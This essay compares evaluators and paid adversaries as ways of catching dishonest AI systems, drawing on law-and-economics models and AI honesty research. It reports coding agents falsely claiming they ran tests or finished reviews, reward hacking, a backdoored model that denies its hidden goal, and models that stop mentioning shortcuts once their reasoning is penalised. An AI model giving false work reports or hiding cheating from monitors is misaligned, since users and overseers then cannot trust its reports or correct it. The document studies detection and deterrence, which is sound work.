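# Should Dishonesty in AI Systems Be Caught by Evaluators or by Adversaries?

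## What an AI honesty failure is and who could catch it

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Companies now build them into agents, which take a goal, edit files, run commands and search the web, sometimes for hours, and then write a report on what they did. The person who set the task usually hasn't watched the agent work, and decides whether to accept the work based mostly on the report.

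Some of these reports are false, and sometimes the system had the contrary evidence in its own records. One proposal for catching false reports relies on an *evaluator* (or overseer), assigned to check the system's output and to reward, correct or block it. A rival proposal relies on *adversaries*, people or AI systems that gain by exposing another's false statement, even long after it was made. Which works better depends partly on what counts as dishonesty in a machine.

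### Dishonesty and error

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, run the project's tests and report the result. The agent edits the code, never runs the tests, and reports that they all passed. Its session log lists every command it issued, and none of them ran the tests.

An AI system commits an honesty failure when it states or implies something that conflicts with what it has reason to believe. For example, a coding agent might report that its tests passed when it never ran them. If the agent did run the tests, but a broken script printed "passed" regardless of what the code did, the same report would be just as false and just as harmful to a developer who shipped the code because of it. But it would be an honest mistake, because the agent reported what its evidence showed.

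Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every database instruction, since each one began with a comment. That looks like a bug the agent missed rather than a lie. By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

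The trouble is the word "knows". Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define an "honesty bug" by comparing a system's output with its own judgment at the moment of reporting. Take a proposition *p*, such as "all tests passed". Let S(*j*, *p*) be 1 if the system's judgment *j* affirms *p* and 0 if it denies *p*, and let S(*y*, *p*) be the same for the final output *y*. An honesty bug exists when the situation calls for faithful reporting and, for some *p*,

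S(*j*, *p*) ≠ S(*y*, *p*).

In their worked example, a test fails and the agent notes the failure in its reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers), but then reports that everything passed. For the claim that everything passed, the judgment scores 0 and the output scores 1. A model that invents a book reference and judges it to be real scores 1 on both, so it has no honesty bug. Without the trace, the verdict is "inconclusive", because the log is enough to prove the report false but not to prove that the system judged it false. AI companies may show customers only a summary of the trace, or nothing, so an outsider with a log can often prove that a report is false but can't prove that the system lied.

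*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent. It defines an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. Under this definition, the transcript alone is enough to show that the coding agent overclaimed. The definition also covers a careless agent that ran the tests and misread the failure. Whether such carelessness is dishonesty is arguable, but the distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust the agent's next report.

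They also count failures to disclose, which the definition of an honesty bug leaves out. In 1,140 runs, twelve models reviewed collections of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The researchers built the tasks to be demanding, so these rates do not apply to everyday work.

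Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real work sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them, a figure that includes honest mistakes. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what the action had changed, so an agent that falsely claims to have run its tests is a clear but atypical case.

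*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the breakdowns that developers complained about. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while breakdowns overall became rarer. The growth is not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool, so part of it may come from a change in which tools people used.

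### How training by reward can produce it

Developers train models partly by reward. The model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a task includes running tests, and the grader reads only the final report. A report that the tests passed then gets the same score whether or not the model ran them, and an honest "I did not run the tests" probably scores lower. Over thousands of updates, the model becomes more likely to report a pass even when it has not run the tests.

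Smyth and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of overclaiming but did not test it. They point to OpenAI's account of an earlier model, o3, which made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed those claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which an AI system that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output. The judge's scores rose, but accuracy did not. Another possible explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then not have taught it the difference between finishing a task and claiming to finish it, and it would make false claims only when the work got tedious.

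### Who looks, and when

Who should look for a false report and when they should look are separate choices. The search can fall to an evaluator, who is assigned the job, or to an adversary, who has something to gain from finding a lie. Either could look before or after anyone relies on the output, though it is easy to assume that evaluators only look before and adversaries only after.

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) classifies legal methods by when they intervene and, separately, by whether a private party or the state initiates them. Tort suits, in which victims claim damages, are private and follow harm. Safety regulation is public and can come before harm, as when a restaurant must pass inspection before it opens. But a private party can also act before harm occurs by seeking an injunction, a court order against a dangerous act.

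The same two choices sort the ways of catching a dishonest AI system:

| | Before anyone relies on the output | After someone has relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned evaluator** | Human feedback in training; pre-release testing | Monitoring of a released system; official investigation |
| **Adversary with something to gain** | Debate between AI systems; red teams | Whistleblower suits; class actions |

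An adversary can challenge an AI system's answer before anybody acts on it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, a human or a weaker model judges which is right, and each system is rewarded for winning. Lawsuits come last. In a *qui tam* suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, while a class action joins many people with similar harms in one case.

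Some of these placements are rough. A red team, a group assigned to make a system fail or to find its hidden faults, acts as an adversary but may be employed by the company whose system it attacks. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all the tool-using work that its model GPT-6 Astra does for outside customers. This checking happens after release, but a fast enough monitor could still flag a false report before the customer acts on it. Pre-release testing looks only at samples, so "before" applies to the system but not to each statement it makes. The evaluator who tested the coding agent in spring never sees the report that a developer reads in autumn.

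### The "Truthful AI" proposal

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) set out an early, detailed scheme that covers both columns of the table. It separated honesty (a system asserts only what it believes) from truthfulness (a system asserts only what is true) and argued that standards should aim at truthfulness, because nobody had a dependable way to read a system's beliefs. A developer could also escape an honesty rule by building a system too opaque to have identifiable beliefs. Training that rewarded both honesty and a convenient falsehood might produce a system that believed the falsehood. A large network of AI components might also behave like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be untrue.

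Since no system can be right every time, they proposed a standard of avoiding *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The assessment depends on what information the system had, what AI of the day can understand and how strict the field's standards of evidence are. Why the system made the statement doesn't matter. The agent that never ran its tests fails because it had its own command history. The agent with the broken script probably passes, unless a competent system would have noticed the fault.

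Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. A certification body would examine a system before deployment and approve it only if it is truthful enough. After deployment, an adjudication body would respond to reported statements by ruling on the statement or on the system as a whole. Adjudication therefore needs someone with a reason to complain, and an adversary could fill that role in a scheme made up mostly of evaluators.

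Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. As a partial remedy, they proposed letting AI systems contradict the consensus if they express suitable doubt, and keeping adjudicators from relying heavily on precedent.

### When deception pays

Catching a lie can also prevent the next one. This is deterrence, and the basic condition is short. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its formal economic version to Gary Becker in 1968. A rational actor who is indifferent to risk breaks a rule when

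*g* > *p* × *f*,

where *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of detection and *f* the penalty.

Suppose a human contractor can save $2,000 by skipping the tests and sending the client a false test report. If one in twenty false reports is discovered and the penalty is $30,000, the expected penalty is $1,500, so lying is profitable. If one in ten were discovered, the expected penalty would be $3,000 and lying would lose money. Lying would also lose money if the detection rate stayed at one in twenty but the penalty rose to $50,000, making the expected penalty $2,500.

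Detection costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the simplest version of the theory favours huge fines and rare detection. For the expected fine to equal the harm, the fine must be the harm divided by *p*, the probability of detection. If the false report does 20,000 dollars of damage and one in twenty such reports is detected, the fine must be 400,000 dollars. A small contractor does not have that much, and raising the fine beyond what the contractor owns adds no deterrence.

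A model has no bank account. Its "penalty" is a training update that makes the punished behaviour less probable. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, carry Becker's logic over to a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to have an answer checked. They call a behaviour incentivised only when the training signal raises its probability, with no assumption that the model reasons about reward. Write Ω for the pull toward persuasive wrong answers that ordinary training leaves behind, *r*<sub>A</sub> for the reward when an answer passes and *r*<sub>M</sub> for the lower reward when an audit catches a bad one. Training favours the bad answer when

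Ω > *p* × (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>),

which is the same inequality under other names. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a pull of 0.4, the auditor has to check more than a fifth of the answers before training pushes the other way.

The auditor also responds to rewards, so *p* changes during training. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for each catch, loses 0.5 for each *false positive* (an honest answer wrongly flagged) and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing then raises its expected reward only while fewer than 60% of answers are good. As the solver improves, the auditor audits less, and the solver can again gain from bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training, and with a small model they cut hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%. Hallucinations include honest errors, so this is only indirect evidence about lying.

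Some models appear to respond to what they have learned about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers used invented documents to teach a model either that its grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while company leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. As they predicted, this belief had more effect on a version of the model from late in reinforcement learning. When that version had learned that the grader rewards completion, it still broke an explicit promise 87% of the time at the end of the training.

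Whether or not a model reasons this way, a training update can penalize only dishonesty that someone catches while the developer is still training the model or its successor. A court judgment two years after the lie costs the company money but doesn't change the model's weights. The company then has to decide whether honest models would cost less than another lawsuit.

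## The case for catching it at the evaluator

An evaluator can catch a false report before it does harm. When the coding agent reports that every test passed, an automatic check can search the session log for the test command, rerun the tests and hold the work back if the report was false. The developer never ships the broken code, so nobody has to prove later how much damage it did or who should pay. That matters most when no payment could repair the damage, as when an agent reports a backup it never made and then deletes the only copy of a customer database. It also matters when the damage exceeds everything the responsible party owns.

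The evaluator can also choose how much to check. A company might verify every claim about deleted data and one in fifty claims about reworded comments, then quickly change those rates if something goes wrong. If the evaluator picks some reports at random, it will see honest ones as well as false ones, and can estimate how often the model lies and how often its own alarms are false. An adversary who reports only the lies it finds can't supply either number.

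Evaluators are also useful in training, because an automatic evaluator can often score an attempt within seconds. It can reward honesty by scoring "I did not run the tests" above a false claim that they passed, and it can do this thousands of times before release, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after.

Someone still has to decide how much checking is enough, and a company that saves money by checking less may check too little. If whoever exposed a lie were paid for it, the amount of checking would instead depend on how long people found it profitable to keep searching. They would usually search too much or too little, for reasons set out in two economic analyses from the 1970s.

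### Why paid enforcers search too much

Gary Becker and George Stigler had proposed that private enforcers should keep the fines of the offenders they catch. In reply, Landes and Posner (1974) argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that such enforcers would search too hard. They start with a case where every violation is detected, so the right fine equals the harm. If the harm grows, the fine should rise with it and attract more enforcement, just as a higher price attracts more production.

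But lawmakers who want to save on detection set the fine well above the harm, as in the earlier example of a $400,000 fine for $20,000 of damage. A public agency can set a fine that high without changing its staffing, but a private enforcer who keeps the fine will search much harder than the lawmakers intended, because exposing $20,000 of harm can earn them $400,000.

Raising the fine also deters some offenders, which leaves fewer to catch. Landes and Posner show that the chance of detection still rises, because each remaining offender is worth more and enforcers spend more on finding each one. This holds even if the enforcement industry as a whole shrinks.

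This comparison uses an ideal public agency that picks the best detection rate and sticks to it. Landes and Posner acknowledged that a case for public enforcement would need a comparison with real agencies, which is much harder to make. A case for catching dishonesty at the evaluator would likewise need a comparison with real evaluators at AI companies, which is also much harder to make.

### Why they search too little when the harm is large

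Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found that private enforcers can also enforce too little, because they have to cover their costs out of fines. When a violation does great harm, it is worth deterring almost everyone, which takes a lot of expensive detection. But people who have been deterred don't pay fines, so the enforcers' income falls just when their costs are highest. A public agency can still pay for the detection because it can run at a loss.

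An example built on Polinsky's formulas shows both mistakes. Suppose 1,000 contractors each have one chance to send a client a false test report. Their gains from lying are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The fine is $100, the most any of them can pay. Catching a fraction *p* of the liars costs 20*p* dollars per contractor, including those who don't lie.

A contractor lies if the gain exceeds the expected fine of 100*p*, so the share who lie is 1 − *p*. The enforcers' profit per contractor is therefore

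100*p*(1 − *p*) − 20*p*.

If anyone can become an enforcer, newcomers arrive until this profit reaches zero, at *p* = 0.8. By then 200 contractors lie, the enforcers catch 160 of them, and the $16,000 in fines equals the enforcers' costs. This calculation does not include the harm from a false report.

It does appear in the social optimum. Let each false report do *h* dollars of harm, and count the contractor's gain as a benefit, since the hours saved are real. Raising *p* by one percentage point deters ten more contractors, each of whom would have done *h* of harm and gained about 100*p*, and it costs another $200. It is worth doing as long as

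10 × (*h* − 100*p*) > 200,

so the best rate is *p* = (*h* − 20)/100, up to a maximum of 1.

| Harm per false report | Best detection rate | Rate private enforcers reach | Social loss from the difference | Payment per catch that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $4,500 | $40 |
| $100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0 | $100 |
| $110 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $500 | $200 |
| $200 | 1.0 | 0.8 | $18,000 | No finite payment |

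At a harm of $70, the best rate is 0.5. But at that rate enforcers would collect $25,000 in fines for $10,000 of work, so more of them would join and push the rate up to 0.8. At a harm of $110, the best rate is 0.9. Only 100 contractors would then lie, and enforcers would catch 90 of them and collect $9,000 for $18,000 of work, so no private enforcer would go that far. The loss from this shortfall is small at first, but once the best rate reaches 1, every extra dollar of harm per report adds $200 to it.

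The first of these mistakes depends on counting the liar's gain as a benefit, as both papers do. If that gain isn't counted, full detection is best whenever the harm exceeds $20, and private enforcers search too little in every row of the table. People who think nobody should profit from a lie will worry more about Polinsky's result than about Landes and Posner's.

Polinsky also suggests paying enforcers something other than the fine. The last column gives the payment that would bring competing enforcers to the best rate. But these payments can be abused. If the payment is $40 per catch and the fine is $100, an offender can offer the enforcer $60 to keep quiet, and both come out ahead. If the payment is $200, an enforcer can get a friend to send a false report, cover the friend's $100 fine and split the remaining $100. Polinsky thought the scheme might still be an improvement, since public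 officials take bribes too.

A single enforcer with no competition would stop at a detection rate of 0.4, because more searching would leave fewer liars to fine. Raising its pay per catch wouldn't fix this, no matter how large the raise, because it would still maximise its income by keeping the rate below 0.5, the level at which half of the contractors still lie.

### A critic paid for each lie it exposes

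Suppose an AI critic replaces the enforcers. It reads another model's reports, earns a reward of 1 for each lie it exposes, and loses 0.01 for each check, which always exposes a lie if there is one. Checking then raises the critic's reward on average only while more than 1% of reports are false. But if a missed lie does 1,000 units of damage, checks remain worthwhile until only one report in 100,000 is false. Between those two rates, training pushes the critic to stop checking when it should continue. The auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments faced a similar problem, since its reward for auditing shrank as the answers improved.

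Trivial lies cause the opposite waste. An agent that skimmed a file and says it read the file "carefully" has perhaps lied, but the lie isn't worth much computing time. If the critic gets the same reward of 1 for exposing it, and such claims are common, the critic will spend most of its effort on them.

Polinsky's repair is easier here than in law because a developer can set the critic's reward and the liar's penalty separately, and neither depends on how much money anyone has. But to choose the right reward, the developer has to estimate how much harm the lies do and how often they should be caught, which is the evaluator's job. Fabrication can also return in a new form if the same model plays both writer and critic and the developer trains it on the sum of the two rewards. If the reward for catching a lie is 200 and the penalty for telling one is 100, the model gains 100 from every lie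 it tells and then exposes.

Critics may also have a reason to delay. Landes and Posner note that an enforcer who learns of a planned crime may wait until the offender has committed it, because the completed crime carries a heavier penalty and so pays more. A critic that is rewarded more for serious lies could likewise gain by letting a small false claim grow into a large one. Landes and Posner doubted that such abuses would be common, since a rival might make the catch first, and they noted that public officials commit them too. Competition might also discourage critics from waiting, but an evaluator whose reward doesn't depend on the number of lies has nothing to gain by waiting.

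### What evaluators can use on AI systems

None of this helps if the evaluator can't recognise a lie. If a model claims it ran tests, a log and a second run may be enough to check the claim. For other claims there may be no record, or the model may have produced the record itself. Researchers have developed several kinds of tools for these cases.

Honesty benchmarks put a model under some pressure to lie and compare what it says with what it appears to believe. In MASK, a widely used benchmark, the prompt may state a fact and then give the model a role in which admitting the fact would be awkward. Other benchmarks first get the model's answer in a neutral setting and treat it as the model's belief. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) distinguishes these fixed tests from interactive ones, where the model carries out changing tasks or deals with other agents. The interactive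 tests are closer to real use.

An evaluator can also read the model's reasoning trace. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor that read the trace could be far better at catching reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was watching, o3-mini. This is encouraging for evaluators, who will often have to check systems more capable than their tools.

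Lie detectors work from further inside the model, using its activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network computes while the model produces text. Researchers collect activations from examples of honest and dishonest statements and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and builds such detectors itself, argues for this approach in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025).

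It argues that a lie which has to stay consistent across many situations probably requires the model to keep track of the truth internally, so a probe should have something to find. A monitor that reads only outputs might miss the lie. To illustrate, FAR.AI trained a model to slip the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions and to deny having any hidden goal. The model kept denying it under repeated questioning, even when threatened with decommissioning, and admitted the goal only when given a password.

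FAR.AI also built a model that judged safety accurately except when it reviewed its own answers about biological weapons, which it always called safe. Another of its models wrote code that returned the letter "b" because the only test expected "b", and confidently defended this solution. A small monitoring model approved the code, even though its instructions warned about exactly this trick. Because FAR.AI built these models to fail, they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

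A simple probe has no goals of its own, so it is hard to imagine it colluding with the model it monitors. It also takes little enough compute to run alongside other checks. If probes can classify statements that the model didn't choose to make, an evaluator could ask the model whether it had answered everything as the user would expect if they had full information, fill in "yes" as the model's answer, and check whether the probe registered a lie. FAR.AI says it is an open question whether this is practical. A bigger question is whether a probe trained on one set of lies will detect different ones.

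In confession training, the developer asks the model, after it has answered, for a second statement about whether the answer followed the instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way in 2025. When the model had lied or left out a failing in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession.

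Keeping the two rewards separate means that an admission doesn't lower the model's reward, so training is less likely to suppress it. But the model isn't penalized for the lie either. Landes and Posner describe a human version of this problem. A thief steals $10 at a time, with a 1% chance of capture and a $1,000 punishment, so each theft has an expected cost of $10. If the thief can turn himself in just before capture and collect the reward for it, the reward cancels the punishment. He only has to return the $10, and the expected cost of a theft drops to ten cents. Confession training may therefore help find lies without doing much to prevent them. The grader also needs an independent way to check whether a confession is true.

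### Is it lying or playing a part?

All of these tools need examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the field doesn't have enough of them. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Without clear examples of this, nobody can measure how well a detector would catch it.

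One difficulty is that an act that looks deceptive may be closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators, but it isn't bluffing the way a poker player does. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or training may simply have built in a habit of harsher wording for some nationalities, and the summaries look the same in either case.

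Another is role-play. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows about a security incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was completely secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked who would be most likely to write such a prompt, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer. It is hard to say that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

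A prompt can also change what the model believes, or at least what it acts as if it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, and they found it more natural to say that the prompt had changed its belief about itself than that it was lying. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it call itself Gemini again. A benchmark that measures a belief in one conversation and assumes the model still holds it in another could label an honest answer as a lie.

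Smith and colleagues also consider several ways around these problems and find none sufficient. Evaluators could look for statements the model believes are false instead of for deceptive intent, but they would still need to know what the model believes. Labels taken from the reasoning trace work well for current models, which usually write out any complicated plan to deceive, but a model that deceives without writing out its plan would be labeled honest. Developers can train a model to lie or to hold a false belief, but then they have to check whether the training produced real deception or a habit.

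Evaluators are well placed to check work reports, because an agent's actions leave evidence. Under a definition of overclaiming like that of Smyth and colleagues, an evaluator doesn't need to determine what the model believed to reject a report that the log contradicts. Smith and colleagues are themselves hopeful about studying agents, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence than two statements that contradict each other. Evaluators can also vary the situation, for instance by removing whatever the model stood to gain from the lie, and see whether the behaviour changes.

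Rewarding adversaries wouldn't remove the labelling problem either. Someone has to decide that a statement was a lie before a critic can be rewarded for exposing it. If those decisions are unreliable, the critic will learn to make whatever accusations tend to succeed.

The reply is much weaker for a capable model that deceives strategically and never writes down its plan. Nobody knows yet how often a probe would catch such a model, because there is no trustworthy set of such cases to test it on. A company deciding whether to delay a release would want better evidence than a warning from a probe whose error rate is unknown. So evaluators can justify blocking a false report today, but they can't certify that a model is honest because a probe detects no deception.

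### When a penalty hides the evidence

A different objection applies even when the detector works. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

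Signs of reward hacking in the solutions also rose by 26% over the same training. If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

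This was a small run and not part of any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Other companies' models might respond less strongly. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

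The evaluators' answer is to read the reasoning but keep it out of the reward. Google's comparison run supports this. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had found that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfied the monitor could help when the training pressure was light. Under heavier pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

This answer weakens part of the case for evaluators, which was that they can feed what they find straight back into training, because they now have to hold some of it back. They can still penalize a false report when the log or a second test run proves it false. But if the proof comes from the model's reasoning, penalizing even just the report would teach the model that candid reasoning leads to penalties. A critic rewarded for finding lies would create the same pressure if it read the reasoning, so this is a reason to be careful about which evidence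 is used for penalties, whoever finds the lie.

Probes might avoid some of the trouble. FAR.AI expects models to find it harder to hide from a probe than from a monitor that reads text, at least in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training acts more directly on outputs than on activations, and a model that suppresses its internal representations tends to become less capable. FAR.AI reports surprisingly little hiding in its own experiments, though it acknowledges that some earlier work suggested the opposite. Chen and colleagues list models learning to evade such tools among the field's main unsolved problems.

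Evaluators can also use what they find to fix the training instead of punishing the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If evaluators find that false reports of test results become more common because the grader reads only the final report, the developer can have the grader run the tests, without basing any of the reward on the model's reasoning.

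## The case for leaving it to motivated adversaries

A salaried evaluator earns the same whether or not they find a lie. If the company that sells the model also employs the evaluator, it may not welcome a discovery that delays a release. An adversary who profits from exposing false reports will search without supervision and should be harder to pay off.

### Keeping the whole fine

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, wanted to stop enforcers from taking bribes. Take again the contractor who saves $2,000 with a false test report but has a one-in-ten chance of a $30,000 fine, so lying doesn't pay. Suppose the inspector who finds the report earns a salary and keeps none of the fine. Any bribe under $30,000 would leave both better off than the fine would, so they might agree on $15,000. The expected cost of lying is then $1,500, and lying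 pays again. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) identify the basic harm of bribery as weaker deterrence, because the offender pays less than the law intended.

If the inspector were instead a private enforcer who kept the whole $30,000 fine, the enforcer would have no reason to take $15,000 to drop the case, and the contractor would have no reason to offer more than $30,000. Any deal would be for roughly the amount of the fine, so the contractor would still expect to lose by lying. The enforcer might accept a little less to avoid the cost of a trial. If a trial would cost the enforcer $5,000, any offer above $25,000 would be better than going to court. Becker and Stigler also wanted enforcers who lost a case to pay the defendant's legal expenses, which would discourage weak accusations.

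They also proposed paying salaried officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that an official caught taking a bribe would lose a good job. An AI company could pay its evaluators this way, but someone would still have to catch the bribe, which probably wouldn't be cash. A company might promote the people who approve releases on time, or renew the contracts of outside testers who cause no trouble, and either could cost the company far less than the penalty it avoids.

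Letting enforcers keep the fine does not stop blackmail. Landes and Posner treat blackmail as private enforcement, since the blackmailer finds a violation and makes the violator pay. This may deter as well as a fine if the target is guilty, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that corrupt enforcers can also threaten to frame the innocent. Suppose an honest contractor has a 4% chance of having to pay $30,000 to someone with faked evidence. Honesty now costs $1,200 on average. If lying still costs $3,000, it costs only $1,800 more than honesty, so a contractor who saves $2,000 by lying comes out ahead. The right to keep the fine makes this worse, because a false accuser who wins in court also collects it.

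### The price of silence

Even a settlement for the full fine can leave people deceived. Suppose a customer discovers that a coding agent often reports tests it never ran, and the seller pays the customer $30,000 to keep quiet. That is as much as a court would have made the seller pay, so deterrence is intact. But the seller's other customers keep relying on the agent's test reports when they ship code.

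If publicity would cost the company $500,000 in sales on top of a $30,000 fine, it would gain by paying a customer anything up to $530,000 for silence. A customer who could collect only $30,000 in court would probably accept. Letting the customer keep the whole fine protects against bribes only when exposure would cost the company nothing beyond the fine.

Competition among enforcers can make it harder for an offender to bribe them into silence. Garoupa and Klerman (2010) argue in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that when only one enforcer knows about an offence, a bribe ends the matter. When many know, bribery is futile, because an offender who pays one of them still faces the others, and more can always turn up to demand money. Garoupa and Klerman find that this fits English history between 1200 and 1900, when the government tried many forms of private enforcement and bribery appeared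 where their model predicts it.

Thousands of users can reproduce a false claim that a public chatbot makes regularly, and no company could pay them all to keep quiet. But only five engineers might know about a log showing that an unreleased model deceived its developers. Adversaries are therefore a better safeguard against the first kind of lie than against the second, unless the law gives one of the engineers a reason to speak that outweighs anything the company could pay.

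Competition also wastes effort. Suppose it costs $4,000 to investigate a suspicious report, any competent investigator would find the lie, and the first to prove it collects $30,000. If seven investigators enter with equal chances, each can expect about $4,290, which still covers the cost. Together they spend $28,000 to find what one of them could have found for $4,000. An exclusive right to investigate would avoid this waste, but some duplication is needed to make bribery futile, because an offender facing a single investigator has only one person to bribe.

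The law could also avoid a race by reserving the claim for the victim. That only works if victims notice and complain.

### Patrols and fire alarms

Some political scientists had criticised the US Congress for neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered that Congress preferred a method that took less time and effort. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and then respond to complaints.

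Magazinnik sets out the reasoning in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a 2020 lecture course at MIT. Legislators want credit from voters and want to avoid blame. On patrol, they would spend many hours on decisions that no voter minds, whereas a complaint comes from someone who does mind and has already paid for most of the investigation. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators would also learn more from complaints. Patrols cover only a sample of what an agency does, and laws are often so vague about their goals that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until someone affected objects.

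An AI company patrols when its evaluators read a sample of sessions. It would install alarms by giving users the full session log and a way to dispute what the system told them. Users often know things that an evaluator doesn't. If an agent claims to have listed every important clause in a lease, a tenant with a dog will notice that the clause about pets is missing, while an evaluator reading the same session might not.

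Relying on complaints costs Congress little, partly because other people pay to find the violations. An AI company that cut its testing and waited for complaints would save money in the same way, but its customers would do the checking, perhaps at a higher total cost. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress held an oversight hearing on them. This is some evidence that following up on violations works, but Congress can hold a hearing after either a complaint or its own monitoring, so the finding doesn't show which is the better way to find violations.

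Complaints also give a skewed picture. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes Canice Prendergast's analysis of agencies that hand out benefits. People complain when an agency refuses them a benefit, but not when it grants one by mistake, just as students dispute low grades and never high ones. Similarly, a user is unlikely to object when a chatbot falsely praises their weak business plan. If a developer learned about dishonesty only from complaints, it would hear a lot about unwelcome answers and little about flattery, and training on those complaints could make the model more flattering.

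Adversaries who complain too often may be ignored. Cameron and Gordon discuss appeals court judges whose dissents alert the Supreme Court to rulings it might want to reverse. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. Similarly, if a company disputed every answer from a competitor's model, whoever had to rule on the disputes might stop paying attention.

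Cameron and Gordon's model concerns elections, where a challenger has a strong incentive to expose what an incumbent did wrong. They conclude that such accusations can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. A session log lets users prove that an AI's report of its work is false, but the company decides how much of the log users see, and therefore which complaints they can prove.

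### Two advocates against one investigator

After a complaint, someone has to gather evidence for and against the disputed statement. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, showed that two advocates, each paid to win for one side, can be cheaper and more thorough than one neutral investigator. Their argument starts from the point that if nobody can see how hard an investigator has worked, the investigator's pay has to depend on the decision that follows.

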